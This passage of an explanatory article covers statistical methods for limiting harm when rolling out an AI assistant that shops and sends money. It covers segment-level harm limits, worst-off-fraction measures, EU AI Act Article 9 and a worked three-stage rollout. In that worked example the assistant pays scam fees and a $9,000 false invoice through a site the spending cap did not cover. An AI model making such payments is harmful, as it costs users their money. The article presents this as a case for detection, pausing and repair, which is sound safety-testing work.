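3K² exp(−T ÷ (32R² H ln K)),

where R measures the noise in a single result and is ½ for yes-or-no outcomes. Mukherjee and Moharir also prove that on some problems no algorithm's error can depend on T and H in a fundamentally better way. But the constants in the two results differ by a factor of thousands, so they are no guide to how many sessions to plan for.

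In the example, the three quantities are about 1.55 million, 27,000 and 22,000. Nearly all the difficulty is in distinguishing B from C, whose averages differ by 0.14 percentage points. The approximation used earlier for naming the worst segment gives a minimum of about 91,000 sessions for that comparison. FCSR's error bound would require roughly 86 million sessions for a 5 percent chance of error, partly because the bound does not account for harm being rare. A company in this position should check that both versions are feasible and then choose on other grounds, such as cost.

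FCSR did best in simulations where options with high averages failed on an attribute. In one, nine of ten options had an average of 0.74 but an attribute at 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. The only feasible option had an average of 0.70, and FCSR found it much more reliably than the three simpler methods. When every option was clearly feasible, a method that made no extra feasibility checks did slightly better.

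FCSR also did best on real film ratings, with budgets of 500 and 1,000 samples. But the option with the highest average was also the only feasible one, so the test didn't require trading a higher average for feasibility.

Other methods run until they reach a set level of confidence. *Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Dharod, Sravani and colleagues, 2024) describes one that concentrates on the leading option and its closest rival among those that might be feasible. In the paper's experiments, this method took fewer samples than first removing all the infeasible options and then choosing the best of the rest.

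Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, consider a tester who can measure performance and each constraint separately, as chemists do with a drug's potency and toxicity. Their algorithm rules out each bad option by showing either that it performs worse or that it breaks a constraint, whichever is easier. This approach would suit a company that measures average harm on random sessions and checks segments with targeted test conversations. The company could reject a version with one terrible segment without measuring its average harm precisely, and it wouldn't need to examine every segment of a version whose average harm is clearly worse.

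### Fairness during the test

The two-limit rule concerns the harm people suffer. Researchers have also designed experiments that control who gets to try each option, so that access is fair.

*Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) gives each option a minimum share of the samples while looking for the best one. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues) extends this to subgroups. Its algorithm, F-CTSD, looks for the best treatment for each subgroup while giving every treatment to at least a fraction q of the participants in that subgroup.

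This requirement provably multiplies the minimum sample size by at most 1/q. If q is 1 percent, the increase could be as much as a hundredfold, but it was much smaller in a simulation with ten treatments and ten subgroups. F-CTSD needed 170 samples on average, compared with 115 for a similar algorithm without the fairness rule. Sampling the treatments evenly took 179, so F-CTSD saved only about 5 percent by adapting to the results.

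Two features make F-CTSD a poor fit for limiting harm. It weights errors by share:

Σ (subgroup's share × probability of choosing the wrong treatment for it) ≤ δ.

This guarantee has the same weakness as an average limit. If δ is 5 percent and retired people make up 3 percent of users, the algorithm could choose the wrong version for them every time and still meet the condition.

The other feature is the minimum itself, which gives every subgroup a chance to try each treatment. That is useful when the treatments might be beneficial, but if a version might be harmful, the minimum forces some people in every segment to use it. A company would do better to set a minimum number of *reviewed* sessions for each segment, so that it learns about small segments without exposing more of their members.

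### Harm among the worst-off fraction

Other measures fall between the average and the worst segment. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose a fraction α and measure the highest average loss in any group that makes up at least that fraction of the population. In finance, the same quantity is called *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases.

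With known segments, a company can calculate it by ranking them from most to least harmful and averaging over the first α of use. Take the earlier example of a 2 percent segment with a harm rate of 30 percent, where everyone else has a rate of 0.5 percent. The worst 10 percent of users consist of that segment and another 8 percent of users, so their harm rate is

(2 × 30% + 8 × 0.5%) ÷ 10 = 6.4%.

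| Worst-off fraction of users | Average harm among them |
|---|---|
| 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 12.3% |
| 10% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 1.68% |
| 100% | 1.09% |

The bottom row is the ordinary average, and the top row is the worst segment. A company that finds the average too lenient and the worst segment too hard to measure could set a limit for a row in between.

It could also fix the limit and find the smallest fraction that meets it. Here, the harm rate among the worst-off falls to 5 percent when the fraction reaches about 13 percent, so every group at least that large has a harm rate of at most 5 percent. Li and colleagues call this fraction a certificate of robustness, and smaller is better.

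This measure is most useful when a company doesn't know how to divide its users. It covers every group that the company could define from recorded characteristics, including combinations such as retired people who speak Portuguese. Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the population share of the smallest group the tester wants to protect. In data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5 percent of patients, so α would be 5 percent.

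Segments much smaller than α still get little protection. If the segment in the example had only 0.2 percent of users, the worst 2 percent of users would have a harm rate of 3.45 percent, which is below a 5 percent limit.

To find the worst-off users, the company has to estimate each kind of user's risk rather than take the worst sessions. In the example, 1.09 percent of sessions are harmful, so the worst 2 percent of sessions would have a harm rate of 54.5 percent even if everyone faced the same risk. Li and colleagues use one part of the data to train a model that predicts the loss from people's characteristics, then use another part to calculate the average loss among those with the highest predictions. They also correct for errors in the predictions. As with CLASH, the result depends on which characteristics the company has recorded.

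### Separate limits for grave events

A harm rate counts a late delivery and an emptied bank account equally unless the company distinguishes between them. For ordinary losses, the company can use a weighted score, such as dollars lost per session, and apply both the average limit and the segment limits to that score.

A weighted score is hard to measure for grave events, and it lets a company offset them by reducing minor harm. Suppose again that an emptied account counts as much as 1,000 wrong orders. If a new version makes 2,000 fewer wrong orders per million sessions, it could empty two more accounts per million and get the same score. A separate limit on emptied accounts prevents this trade-off.

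It is difficult to show that a system meets such a limit. If the limit were one in 100,000 for each segment, every segment would need the 300,000 clean sessions calculated earlier. Retired people account for 3 percent of sessions, so they would reach 300,000 only after all users together had reached ten million. Even if the true rate in a segment were half the limit, there would be a 78 percent chance of at least one case in those 300,000 sessions, and the system would fail the test.

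When a company can't get enough sessions, its best option is usually a safeguard that works even if the model behaves badly. For example, a $200 daily spending cap enforced by the payment system prevents the assistant from emptying most accounts. If a safeguard can fail, the company can test it separately. Suppose the assistant attempts a dangerous transfer in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions, and the safeguard misses fewer than one in 100 of those attempts. Dangerous transfers then get through in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions. About 4,050 clean tests, roughly 3,700 of the assistant and 370 of the safeguard, are enough to show both rates with 95 percent confidence overall. But the safeguard tests must resemble the attempts the assistant would make in use.

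The company can also exclude a segment from the dangerous feature, which makes sense if its members face a higher risk and can do without that feature. For example, retired people might still be able to use the assistant to write email, but no longer to send money.

Evidence from earlier versions or other segments is of limited help. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a 2026 paper on driverless cars, calculates how much clean driving in one setting should increase confidence in another. In its example, the new setting has fewer difficult conditions than the old one. With 200 clean runs in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 percent, and more runs from the old setting would have added little. Clean sessions from software developers would probably increase confidence even less for retired people, who may well face more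 risk than developers.

Another option is to expand slowly enough to limit the total damage. Aircraft makers have to do this, since a new type of aircraft might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful type makes tens of millions of flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification initially needs to establish confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for driverless cars, called "confidence bootstrapping".

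For the assistant, 30,000 clean sessions would put the upper bound on the rate of emptied accounts at one in 10,000. If the next stage had 10,000 sessions, the company could expect at most about one case. The clean sessions wouldn't show that the system meets its limit of one in 100,000, and running the next stage would mean accepting a risk to somebody's savings. If even one case would be unacceptable and no safeguard is good enough, the company should delay the feature.

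### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as one for hiring or credit decisions, must take measures to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The risk that remains after these measures must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text.

A hazard is a source of harm, such as a mistaken payment, not a group of people, so the provision supports separate limits for grave events more directly than it supports segment limits. Article 9 has a weaker requirement for groups of people. The company must consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect under-18s and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't have to set a separate limit for any of them.

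Article 9 also requires companies to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined in advance. It gives no numbers, so a company could meet this requirement with an average limit, a segment limit or both, provided they suit the system's purpose.

These rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. In general, the rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin to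 apply, according to a provision reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Companies also have little official guidance on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. An assistant that shops and sends email probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so its developer wouldn't have to follow Article 9, though it is still a useful model.

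### A rollout in three stages

Suppose the company that built the assistant now starts again with a written plan. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for a limited release in advance, and using the riskiness of a change to decide how many users get it, for how long, who must approve it and who can reverse it. Because the assistant can spend money, the company puts it in the highest risk category and gives the head of safety the power to stop the rollout at any time.

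The average limit is 1 percent and the segment limit is 5 percent. The segments are software developers, office workers, students, retired people and blind users. Each blind user also belongs to one of the other four segments. The payment system enforces a $200 daily spending cap because the company can't collect enough sessions to test directly for large losses.

Each segment has two running scores, which start at 1 in every stage because the users and the software may have changed.

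- The *clearing score* is the running score from the earlier sections, which compares a harm rate of 5 percent with one of 2 percent. The company clears the segment if the score falls to one in 60.
- The *alarm score* compares 10 percent with 5 percent. A harmful session multiplies it by 2 and a harmless one by 0.947. The company pauses the segment if the score reaches 300.

Over all three stages, these thresholds keep the chance of a false all-clear under 5 percent for each segment, and the chance of any false alarm under 5 percent. The company separately tests average harm on a random sample at the end of each stage.

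| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Average passes and the segment is clear | **Widen** access for that segment |
| Segment is neither clear nor in alarm | **Hold**: current users keep access, but nobody new joins |
| Segment's alarm score reaches 300 | **Pause that segment** |
| Average test is inconclusive | **Hold** every segment |
| Average is clearly above 1%, or one grave event occurs | **Pause all** segments |

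A pause takes priority over a hold, and a hold over widening. The next table shows what happens, giving the number of harmful sessions out of the sessions reviewed.

| Segment | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 24 of 6,000: widen | 12 of 3,100: widen | 13 of 3,100: clear |
| Office workers | 15 of 2,500: widen | 8 of 1,280: widen | 7 of 1,280: clear |
| Students | 6 of 1,200: widen | 3 of 620: widen | 4 of 620: clear |
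| Retired people | 15 of 300: hold | 20 of 160: pause | 2 of 300: clear |
| Blind users | 0 of 40: hold | 1 of 40: hold | 0 of 40: undecided |
| Whole rollout | Average passes | Average passes | Grave event: pause all |

In stage 1, the results for the first four segments are the same as in the opening example. Average harm is 0.6 percent. If the true average were 1 percent, the chance of so few harmful sessions would be less than one in 10,000. The company widens access for developers, office workers and students.

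Retired people have an observed harm rate of exactly 5 percent. Their clearing score is 132, far too high to clear them, but their alarm score is only 0.007. The same record would be strong evidence that they were above a 2 percent limit, so the looser limit protects them less here. The hold limits the damage by keeping more retired people from joining while engineers investigate the errors.

In stage 2, the three cleared segments produce ten times as many sessions. Reviewers read a random 5,000 of those and every session from the segments on hold. Scammers send emails about unpaid parcel fees, and the assistant pays some of the fees. Retired people receive many of these emails. After 160 sessions from the retired segment, 20 of them harmful, its alarm score reaches about 540 and the company pauses the segment.

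Average harm for the stage is 0.48 percent, lower than in stage 1. Those 20 harmful sessions hardly affect the average, because the stage has about 97,000 sessions. With only an average limit, the company would have continued the rollout for everyone.

Engineers change the assistant so that it asks before paying anyone new. They replay the scam emails to check that the fix works, then restore access for the retired people who had it before.

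**Stage 3.** After the repair, only 2 of 300 sessions from retired people are harmful, their clearing score falls to 0.0006, and average harm is low again. The company is about to widen access for four of the five segments when an office worker reports that the assistant has paid a false invoice for $9,000. The payment went through a supplier's website that the spending cap didn't cover.

One case in hundreds of thousands of sessions would not affect any of the harm rates. The company pauses all the segments anyway, because the plan requires it and because the case shows a gap in the safeguard. Once engineers close the gap, the company repeats the third stage before widening access further.

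The result for blind users is still undecided after three stages, although only one of their 120 sessions was harmful. The segment is too small to clear, because clearing it takes at least 132 harmless sessions in one stage and blind users produce about 40. The hold makes this worse by keeping new users out, so the segment can never produce more evidence. If the company does nothing, a rule meant to protect blind users will permanently exclude most of them.

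The company should therefore gather the evidence. It can first test the assistant with screen readers and simulated purchases. It can then invite blind volunteers, tell them about the risk, refund any losses and give them a lower spending cap. If the true harm rate for blind users is 1 percent, showing that this segment is within its limit will take about 190 sessions on average, about two of them harmful. If too few people volunteer, the company can offer blind users a version that fills the basket and leaves the payment to them.
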